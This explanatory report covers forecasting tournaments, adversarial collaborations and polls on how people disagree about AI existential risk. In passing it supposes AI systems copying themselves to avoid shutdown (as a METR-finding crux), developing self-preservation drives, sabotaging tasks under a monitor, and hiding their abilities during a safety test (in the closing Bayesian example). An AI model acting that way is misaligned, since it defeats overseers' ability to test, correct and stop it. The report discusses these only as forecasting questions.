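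### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament on questions that no experiment can answer, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Its 169 participants forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were experts on at least one of these threats, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

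According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute designed the process to make participants share their reasoning as well as their forecasts. In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and after that in teams that mixed the two groups. In the last stage, they could read another team's reasoning and revise their forecasts again.

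Money is an awkward incentive here, since nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that most of the rewards were instead for writing arguments that persuaded others, predicting smaller events on the way to a disaster (such as a limited nuclear exchange), and guessing what other people would forecast. Paying for these guesses gives participants a reason to think carefully about a distant question, but it rewards them for knowing what people believe rather than for being right.

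The superforecasters and the AI experts gave very different median forecasts for 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. They would find this puzzling if people weighed evidence like ideal statisticians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they think, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong for decades. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

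That pattern also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it surpasses people has no reason to make extreme forecasts for the next three years. Better evidence comes from another finding by Karger and colleagues, that the same participants expected other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk to be higher than they were. This was a mistake regardless of how AI develops, although it concerned other people's views rather than AI itself.

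Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had not argued enough. Scott Alexander thought that many participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk, and that they could not absorb it in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant complained that discussion had declined over time, and another complained that he had noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning.

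### Eight weeks in 2023

The institute responded with a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe in their report on the roots of disagreement about AI risk. The project had 11 people on each side. The low-risk group was made up of nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom the institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

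Before the discussions began, the institute asked the low-risk group to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be humanity's most important century. Most of that group also attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind. Both groups argued on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators joined about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when people became combative. The median participant spent 80 hours on the project in the low-risk group and 31 in the concerned group.

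| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Average at the start | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Low-risk group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Nearly all the movement came from the concerned side, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were beginning to take the danger seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 weeks before the project started. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans appeared, another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the third gave no reason. By their own accounts,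 the discussions could have persuaded at most three of the six.

In the low-risk group, five people raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The group's median forecast rose slightly while its average fell, which looks more like random drift than persuasion.

The researchers considered four explanations for why such long discussions had so little effect.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

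At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers largely matched, which suggests that they did not disagree because they had failed to listen to each other. On the skeptical side, members of both groups wrote that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. On the concerned side, both groups listed the difficulty of alignment, the speed of recent progress and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless.

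The low-risk group often gave precaution, the idea that people should prepare for an extreme danger even if it is unlikely, as one of the best arguments for concern. The concerned group mentioned it much less. Precaution may be the most persuasive reason to worry for someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, but someone who puts it at 25% does not need that argument to justify concern.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is probably not the main cause, and call their evidence moderate. Both judgments seem right. The researchers compared the lists themselves instead of using blind judges, as an Ideological Turing Test would, and a participant can write "alignment is hard" without being able to say why a particular solution would fail. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, people who could reproduce most of their opponents' arguments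 after dozens of hours were unlikely to change their minds if they heard them again.

### Whether events before 2030 would settle it

The second explanation is that the groups expected different things to happen over the next few years. If so, they should agree about the risk once they know what has happened. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The researchers then calculated how much each answer should narrow the disagreement between pairs of opponents.

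The best question was whether METR would find that leading models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The median forecast was 25% among concerned participants and 1% in the low-risk group. The report illustrates the question's effect with a concerned participant and an unconcerned one, under the aliases Yael and Blake.

| | Chance of the METR finding | Risk forecast now | If METR finds it | If METR does not |
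|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

The researchers expect the answer to remove about 5% of this pair's disagreement, or roughly one percentage point. If METR finds these abilities, Yael will become more worried and Blake will hardly react, so their disagreement will grow. They are likely to move closer only because both think METR will probably find no such abilities, in which case Yael will become a little less worried and move toward Blake's view.

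People on the same side interpreted even this good crux differently. Most of the low-risk group thought such a finding would be alarming. Some of the concerned group agreed, because it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others in that group would have been reassured that testers had caught the danger in time.

Many popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median person on each side would not change their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government made companies test models before release. Whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems also mattered little to either group's forecasts, which suggests that such results should not bring the two sides together.

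The weakness of single questions does not quite rule out this explanation. The researchers did not ask participants how they would respond to several surprising events together, and a METR finding followed by two deadly AI accidents might change their views far more than the finding alone. The researchers may also have missed better questions. But they did establish that an organiser should not expect one event this decade to end the dispute.

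### When their allies change their minds

For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The low-risk group's question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the group's median member would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates of the risk had halved. If so, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to 6%.

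Neither group trusted the other's authorities nearly as much as its own. Seven of the nine low-risk participants who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecast whatever those researchers decided, so that question would probably widen the disagreement between the two groups.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to be treating their peers' views as a sign of good evidence than following them out of loyalty. If a dozen careful superforecasters became alarmed, they had presumably learned something alarming. The forecasts don't show which explanation is right, but an experiment could. Researchers could show some people a new piece of evidence alone, and show others the same evidence along with the news that their own side had found it persuasive. If the second group changed their views much more, social influence would explain part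 of the difference.

Someone trying to persuade the low-risk group would do best to talk to a respected superforecaster first. Another alignment researcher's endorsement would probably achieve nothing.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation, a difference in long-term expectations, has more support. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% in the low-risk group and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 in the low-risk group.

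Members of the low-risk group gave several reasons for the delay. Many important tasks might still need people, as self-driving cars have. Robots might lag far behind software, and AI might run out of useful training data. Societies might also develop powerful AI but decide not to use it widely. The low-risk group gave this a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 4%.

The groups were much closer to agreement when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction and AI causing either the population to halve or a severe fall in human well-being.

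| When a bad outcome from AI occurs | Concerned group | Low-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. The last row implies that the concerned group saw a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years, and the low-risk group a 30% chance. Several people in the low-risk group said their own forecasts were worryingly high.

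This agreement is easy to overstate, because nobody has a track record on thousand-year forecasts and two people can reach similar totals while fearing different things. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, and the low-risk group gave 0.02%. The low-risk group gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100.

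The difference in timing also matters a great deal for policy, because two people who agree completely about the total risk over a thousand years could still disagree about what to do now. Someone who expects the main danger before 2100 has reason to support an immediate pause, while someone who expects it in the 2300s can let companies continue and leave the problem to people who will know far more.

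### Two ways of starting

The last explanation is that the groups disagree about more than AI. The low-risk group started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction would require an extraordinary series of events. The concerned group reasoned from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

Both ways of thinking can be careful and still lead to very different answers. If extinction requires ten things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total risk is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If survival instead requires ten independent safeguards to hold, each 97% reliable, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. These figures are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' starting medians. The groups disagree about whether disaster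 or survival depends on many conditions all being met, and participants on each side described the disagreement that way.

The groups also disagreed about how much to trust a theoretical argument. One question was whether, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about alignment would agree on a solution that should work in principle. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant would cut their forecast from 25% to 2%, but the median member of the low-risk group would not change theirs. The low-risk group wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system before worrying, and would presumably also want evidence of safety to come from a real system.

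The earlier tournament provides some support from outside AI for the idea that the two groups differ in general outlook. Experts there gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to every cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, although the difference was largest for AI. Even so, "worldview" can become a label for any disagreement that other explanations don't account for. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to measure people's outlook first, with questions that do not mention AI, and then see whether the answers predict their forecasts of AI risk.

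### Limits of the 2023 study

The institute's choice of participants made large changes of mind less likely. The low-risk group had already taken part in the 2022 tournament and had forecast a risk below 1%. Many in the concerned group worked on AI safety. Both groups had heard much of the argument before, and the audience survey at Harvard suggested that people who already know a subject well may change their views less. The results are therefore weak evidence of how eight weeks of discussion would affect a legislator who had never thought about the question.

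Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. The concerned group therefore probably represented the views of one network, though that does not make its arguments worse. Machine-learning engineers who were worried for their own reasons might have found different cruxes.

The project also put much more effort into persuading the low-risk group than into persuading the concerned group, since only the low-risk group had assigned reading and sessions with outside experts. This makes it more striking that the low-risk group did not change its views. The concerned group's firmness is less informative, because its members had no comparable course in the case for low risk.

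With 11 people a side, each median is the sixth-highest forecast, so a fall from 25% to 20% could come from one or two people changing their numbers. Everyone took part in the discussions, so the study had no control group to show how forecasts would have moved without discussion in the spring when GPT-4 came out. A cheap improvement would be to recruit twice as many people, ask half of them only for forecasts at the beginning and end, and compare the two groups.

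### Who was right about the first three years

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's summary of the paper, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

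| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

This is weaker evidence for the experts' view of AI progress than someone worried about AI might think. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that assumes the outcomes were independent. All four resulted largely from language models improving faster than nearly everyone expected, so the fair ratio is probably much closer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

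These results also concern the speed of progress, which is only part of the dispute. A high score on a reading test does not show whether an AI system would want to harm anyone, or whether people could stop it. The results do weaken the low-risk group's argument that the world changes slowly, and superforecasters who relied on that argument should raise their estimates somewhat. But the argument that killing everyone is hard is barely affected.

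The experts did worse than the superforecasters on questions about green technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid change in whatever they study, and AI did change rapidly.

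Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so an organiser who needs a number should use the group's median rather than the forecast of its most impressive member.

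The institute found no link between participants' short-term accuracy and their forecasts of existential risk, though it had hoped that accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk than the least accurate quarter, and every correlation was close to zero.

Neither sceptics about extinction nor advocates of caution can therefore claim that the best forecasters support their view. The lack of a correlation with accuracy also does not prove that accuracy is irrelevant to long-term judgement. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed only slightly, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Many of the questions were also about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so forecasters could score well by predicting that little would happen, a skill that is least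 useful for judging whether something unprecedented will occur.

More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including those on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### AI as an assistant to both sides

Adversarial collaborations are rare partly because they take so much work before anyone collects data. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported using language models for some of this work. Two groups of psychologists disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and specifically about whether they overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the local population.

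The models organised the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments to test them. Researchers on both sides then refined the drafts into two experiments and preregistered their plans. The experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the same group was a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

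This is a better outcome than Kahneman would have predicted, but the AI may not be the reason. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. Both camps could also see the answer to the question before the project ended, which the 2023 participants could not do for a catastrophe in 2100. The method would suit the narrower parts of the AI dispute, such as whether a model helps novices with laboratory work or whether a monitor catches an AI system that tries to sabotage its task.

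The researchers also suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. Impartiality would be harder to establish in a dispute about AI itself. An advocate of caution might reasonably object to a model whose developer would lose money under the policy at issue, and an accelerationist might suspect a model from a company that campaigns for regulation. The two sides could give the same instructions to models from several developers and publish all the drafts.

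## How far opinion about AI has split into camps

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the two groups in its 2023 study because they disagreed, so the study doesn't show how divided other people are. Among American voters, most of the disagreement over AI is within the parties, although people often call the whole argument polarised. An organiser who believes this may invite one speaker from each political party or prepare for a hostile audience. Experts who argue in public are further apart than voters, but nobody seems to have measured how much the camps dislike each other.

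### Three meanings of "polarised"

Researchers judge how far apart opinions are by looking at how answers spread along a scale, and in particular whether they cluster towards the two ends. Opinions can also line up with party or some other group, which political scientists call sorting. The simplest measure of sorting by party is the gap between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer.

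How far apart people are on AI is a separate question from whether they divide by party. Suppose half of an audience wants to ban superintelligence and the other half wants no rules at all. Their views are far apart, but if both parties' supporters split evenly on the question, the divide isn't partisan. If instead every Democrat wants two safety tests before a model's release and every Republican wants one, opinion follows party exactly, although the policies are nearly the same.

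People can also dislike those on the other side. Researchers usually measure this by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards a group, from 0 to 100. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats rated the other party at 23 on average, and 252 Republicans rated it at 36. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), researchers asked 1,800 Americans to rate, in the same way, people who shared their position on an issue and people who opposed it. The respondents rated those who shared their position 47 points higher on average. Nobody appears to have asked accelerationists and advocates of caution to rate each other, so the belief that they hate each other rests on anecdotes.

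### What American voters agree on

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. The gap between old and young has narrowed. In 2024, 59% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned, compared with 39% of those under 30. Two years later the figures were 59% and 55%.

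Party differences on this question had also disappeared by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Two years earlier, the figures had been 59% and 46%. The agreement may not last, because concern was falling among Republicans and rising among Democrats.

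Polls from 2026 suggest that the divisions in opinion kept shifting, though the polls asked different questions. In September, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In October, a University of Southern California team asked 2,980 people whether government does enough to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives figures from Navigator Research, a progressive polling group. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives figures from the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger safety rules, and Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* breaks the institute's figures down by party.

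| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin |
| There should be more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | Tech.co |
| Safety tests before release should be mandatory | 72% | 72% | Tech.co |

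Majorities in both parties take the cautious side on every question. In the Navigator poll, 66% of all respondents wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and only 12% wanted less.

The 22-point gap on the pace of AI is real, but it still leaves most of the disagreement inside the parties. A Democrat and a Republican picked at random would differ on whether AI is developing too fast about 48% of the time (0.76 × 0.46 + 0.24 × 0.54). Two random Republicans would differ about 50% of the time (2 × 0.54 × 0.46). A more general measure is the share of all the variation in answers that party accounts for. If p and q are the proportions of two equally large parties that agree with a statement, and m is the average of p and q, then:

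share of variation = (p − q)² ÷ (4 × m × (1 − m))

The result for the pace of AI is about 5%. It would be 64% if nine in ten Democrats agreed with a statement and nine in ten Republicans did not.

The small gap between Democrats and Republicans in AI use at work may have little to do with party. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said in early 2026 that they often used AI at work. Once the researchers allowed for education, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

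### Where the parties do divide

Few people object to a precaution that seems to have no downside, such as an off switch. People agree less when a question mentions a downside or a rival country. In a Politico poll that Goddard (2026) summarises in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether the country should slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

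A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 asked whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. About six in ten Democrats said yes, and about six in ten Republicans preferred that the country act alone. The parties differ by at least as much on the pace of AI, but this 20-point gap matters more to politicians because it puts the two parties' majorities on opposite sides. A debate about a treaty is therefore more likely to divide an audience by party than one about safety tests.

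Trust is the clearest case of growing division, because Pew asked the same questions twice. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, give these shares of people with little or no confidence:

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
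| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

Democrats and Republicans switched positions on whether they trust the government to regulate AI after Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden. Many people's answers probably reflected their view of the president. A Democrat can want much more regulation and still doubt that the Trump administration would do it well. Anderson and Bishop found that in 2025, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States.

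The change in views of companies is smaller but harder to dismiss. A 1-point difference grew to 12 points within two years. The Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations found a similar change, according to The Washington Times (2026). The parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans liked them more and Democrats much less. Democrats may therefore distrust an accelerationist argument more when it comes from someone speaking for a large AI company than when it comes from a professor.

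Voters have not yet decided which party is better on AI. Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll in September 2026 (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In an AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was the better one on AI.

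AI also divides the parties less than older issues do. Another survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 22% of both Democrats and Republicans answered "about the same", compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

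### Camps of belief among the public

Researchers can also look for camps without first sorting people by party. In latent class analysis, a statistical program groups people who give similar answers to a set of questions. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes four such groups in a sample of 5,255. The "Concerned Pragmatists" made up 43% and people in "Extreme Alarm" 29%. In both groups, about two-thirds thought regulation had not gone far enough. "Moderate Skeptics" made up 17%, and many of them were unsure what they thought. The group most excited about AI, the "AI Ambivalent", was the smallest, at 11%.

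Accelerationists thus have no large bloc of public support. It is less certain that people fall into distinct groups, because latent class analysis can sort them into classes even when their opinions vary continuously.

Sophie Borwein and colleagues also found four groups when they surveyed roughly 6,000 Americans and Canadians on who would gain and who would lose from AI. Dolan (2026) reports the results in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. People who expected AI to replace workers and harm consumers favoured policies that delay job losses, such as restrictions on automation. Optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs did line up with party, perhaps because the parties already disagree about protecting jobs and restraining business. The survey measured this division, but the team's conclusion that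 politicians could easily exploit it is a prediction.

### Whether experts form two camps

AI experts are divided even though they know the arguments better than voters do. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 of them how far they agreed with nine statements and identified two clusters of belief. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the danger. Experts in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself.

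These are clusters of statements, which are weaker evidence of camps than clusters of people would be. Field linked two statements if the correlation between them was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, answers to one statement account for only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other (0.25²). Such links could appear even if most experts stood near the middle and leaned slightly to one side or the other.

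The answers suggest that many did. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts gave an average of 3.13 to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.19. It would have been 2 if half the experts had chosen 1 and half 5, and 1.41 if the answers had been evenly spread across the scale. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

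The AI safety researchers did stand apart, averaging 1.57 on the same statement, compared with 3.27 among academics. But they were only about 9% of the sample, and Field recruited most of them through one AI safety fellowship. Only a tenth of the 1,090 people he invited replied. The least worried experts also knew the least about safety research, which he takes as a reason to explain its concepts better. But some of them may have skipped the subject because they found its basic claim implausible.

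A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team as saying that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out a wide range of views. When asked an open question about what worried them most, the researchers gave answers that lent little support to the idea that they are preoccupied with extinction (Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). But an open question reveals what comes to mind first, so someone who names disinformation might still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

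### Where the arguments of public experts part

People who argue about AI in public are more divided. *Why They Disagree*, a December 2025 paper by Koçak, Puranam and Truong, revised in September 2026, examined what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks between 2018 and March 2026.

They used language models to break each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their work with the source and decided on the final version. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. They then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same topic, even if the speakers had never met, and looked for claims that could not both be true. Finally, they identified the root disagreements, which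 would remain even if the speakers resolved the others.

Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and only 16 neutral. Of 98 conclusions about AI's effect on human relationships, 33 were neutral. Opposing arguments directly contradicted each other in 82% of pairs on existential risk, compared with 26% on relationships. Views on existential risk were polarised in the sense of being far apart. However, the sample consists of people whom a podcast host chose to interview, and a host has good reason to prefer guests with firm opinions.

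The table shows what the root disagreements were about. The figures in brackets are the shares we would expect if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Current facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
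| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

Disagreements over definitions account for the rest. On existential risk and jobs, the guests disagreed mainly about what AI will do and how, and much less about what is true now or what people should want. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Values seemed to matter more in the argument about relationships, where the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute that chatbots reduce loneliness but still preferred human company. There were so few arguments on that topic that the difference could be chance.

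Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments the models extracted. This suggests the extraction was reliable but does not test whether the models classified the disagreements correctly. The models' finding about the disagreements does agree with the 2023 forecasting study, in which people had weeks to state their values and still disagreed mainly about how the world works.

Some guests may still have made these forecasts out of loyalty to a camp. Koçak and colleagues analysed what guests said and make no claim about why the guests believed it.

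### What could harden the camps

Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes that are now about forecasts may become conflicts of identity and values. They did not measure any such change, but they could look for one by checking whether disagreements about values became more common over the eight years their archive covers.

The best evidence on how AI becomes a party issue comes from state legislatures. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators around the start of 2022 and studied laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four possible triggers of polarization: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue falls into. Early on, AI had no fixed place in party politics, so sponsors could attach a bill to whichever policy area would raise the least resistance.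 The sponsor of a bill on police software, for example, could present it as a matter of testing government purchases or of racial justice, and the second would bring in a decades-old argument between the parties.

Bipartisan agreement became harder as lobbyists organised and legislators moved from study groups to firm rules. The study probably overstates the early agreement, because only about 2% of invited legislators took part and the researchers chose only laws that had passed. Still, an organiser can use the list of triggers to check whether a motion will revive an old dispute between the parties.

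Party leaders may also influence their supporters' views. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain. Yet 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, so by September 2026 many of them had not adopted his view.

Campaign money now supports both sides. In August 2025, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political groups opposed to strict AI rules, with more than $100 million in commitments. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's political arm $20 million in February 2026. These figures are early commitments, not the amounts the groups had spent by election day.

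Both networks support candidates from both parties, so their money may do more to divide each party internally than to push Democrats and Republicans apart. The political scientist Kyle Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 19* that AI already splits donors, staffers and policy experts across party lines, while its effect on voters is slower and less clear. The investor Reid Hoffman and Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, were on the same partisan side in 2024 but want very different things from AI policy. It is not yet known whether the advertising changes voters' opinions. Researchers could test this by surveying the same voters before and after a campaign, in districts with heavy spending and in similar districts with none.

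Labels and social media are plausible causes, but there is even less evidence for them. Field observes that online argument about extinction has "begun to turn tribal", with people calling each other "doomer" or "accelerationist", but he did not study the labels' effect. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that rival ways of describing AI can create coalitions, and that when one side mobilises, it provokes the other to do the same. His argument is theoretical and draws on historical analogies.

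Labels could do harm by making the other side seem more extreme than it is. People do misjudge their opponents this way on other subjects. In the *Synthetic Contact* study, Republicans scored an average of 3.7 out of 5 on a scale of environmental attitudes, but Democrats guessed 2.2. Republicans guessed 4.0 for Democrats, close to the actual average of 4.2. An accelerationist who knows the other camp mainly from hostile posts about "doomers" might similarly suppose that all its members would bomb data centres.

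Researchers could test this by showing people the same argument for licensing AI models, attributed at random to "a doomer" or "an AI safety researcher". Readers would rate the argument, say how warmly they felt towards its author, and guess what other policies the author supports. If the label changed only how warmly they felt, it would be adding dislike. If it also changed their guesses, it would be making the camps look further apart than they are.

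## When evidence changes minds about AI

Suppose an advocate of caution puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and an accelerationist puts it at 1%. Testers then report that a leading model hid its abilities during a safety test. Both people consider such a report three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. To update, they can use a rule that the clergyman Thomas Bayes worked out in the eighteenth century. It works with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

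new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The advocate of caution starts with odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Tripling them gives 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%. The accelerationist starts with odds of about 0.0101, which triple to 0.0303, a probability of about 3%. They have treated the evidence identically, yet the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to 40. More results of the same strength, each telling them something new, would have these effects:

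| Alarming results so far | Advocate of caution | Accelerationist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| 1 | 43% | 3% | 40 |
| 2 | 69% | 8% | 61 |
| 3 | 87% | 21% | 66 |
| 4 | 95% | 45% | 50 |
| 5 | 98% | 71% | 27 |
| 6 | 99% | 88% | 11 |

The advocate's and the accelerationist's probabilities don't get closer than they were at the start until the sixth alarming result. The advocate's odds stay about 25 times the accelerationist's throughout.

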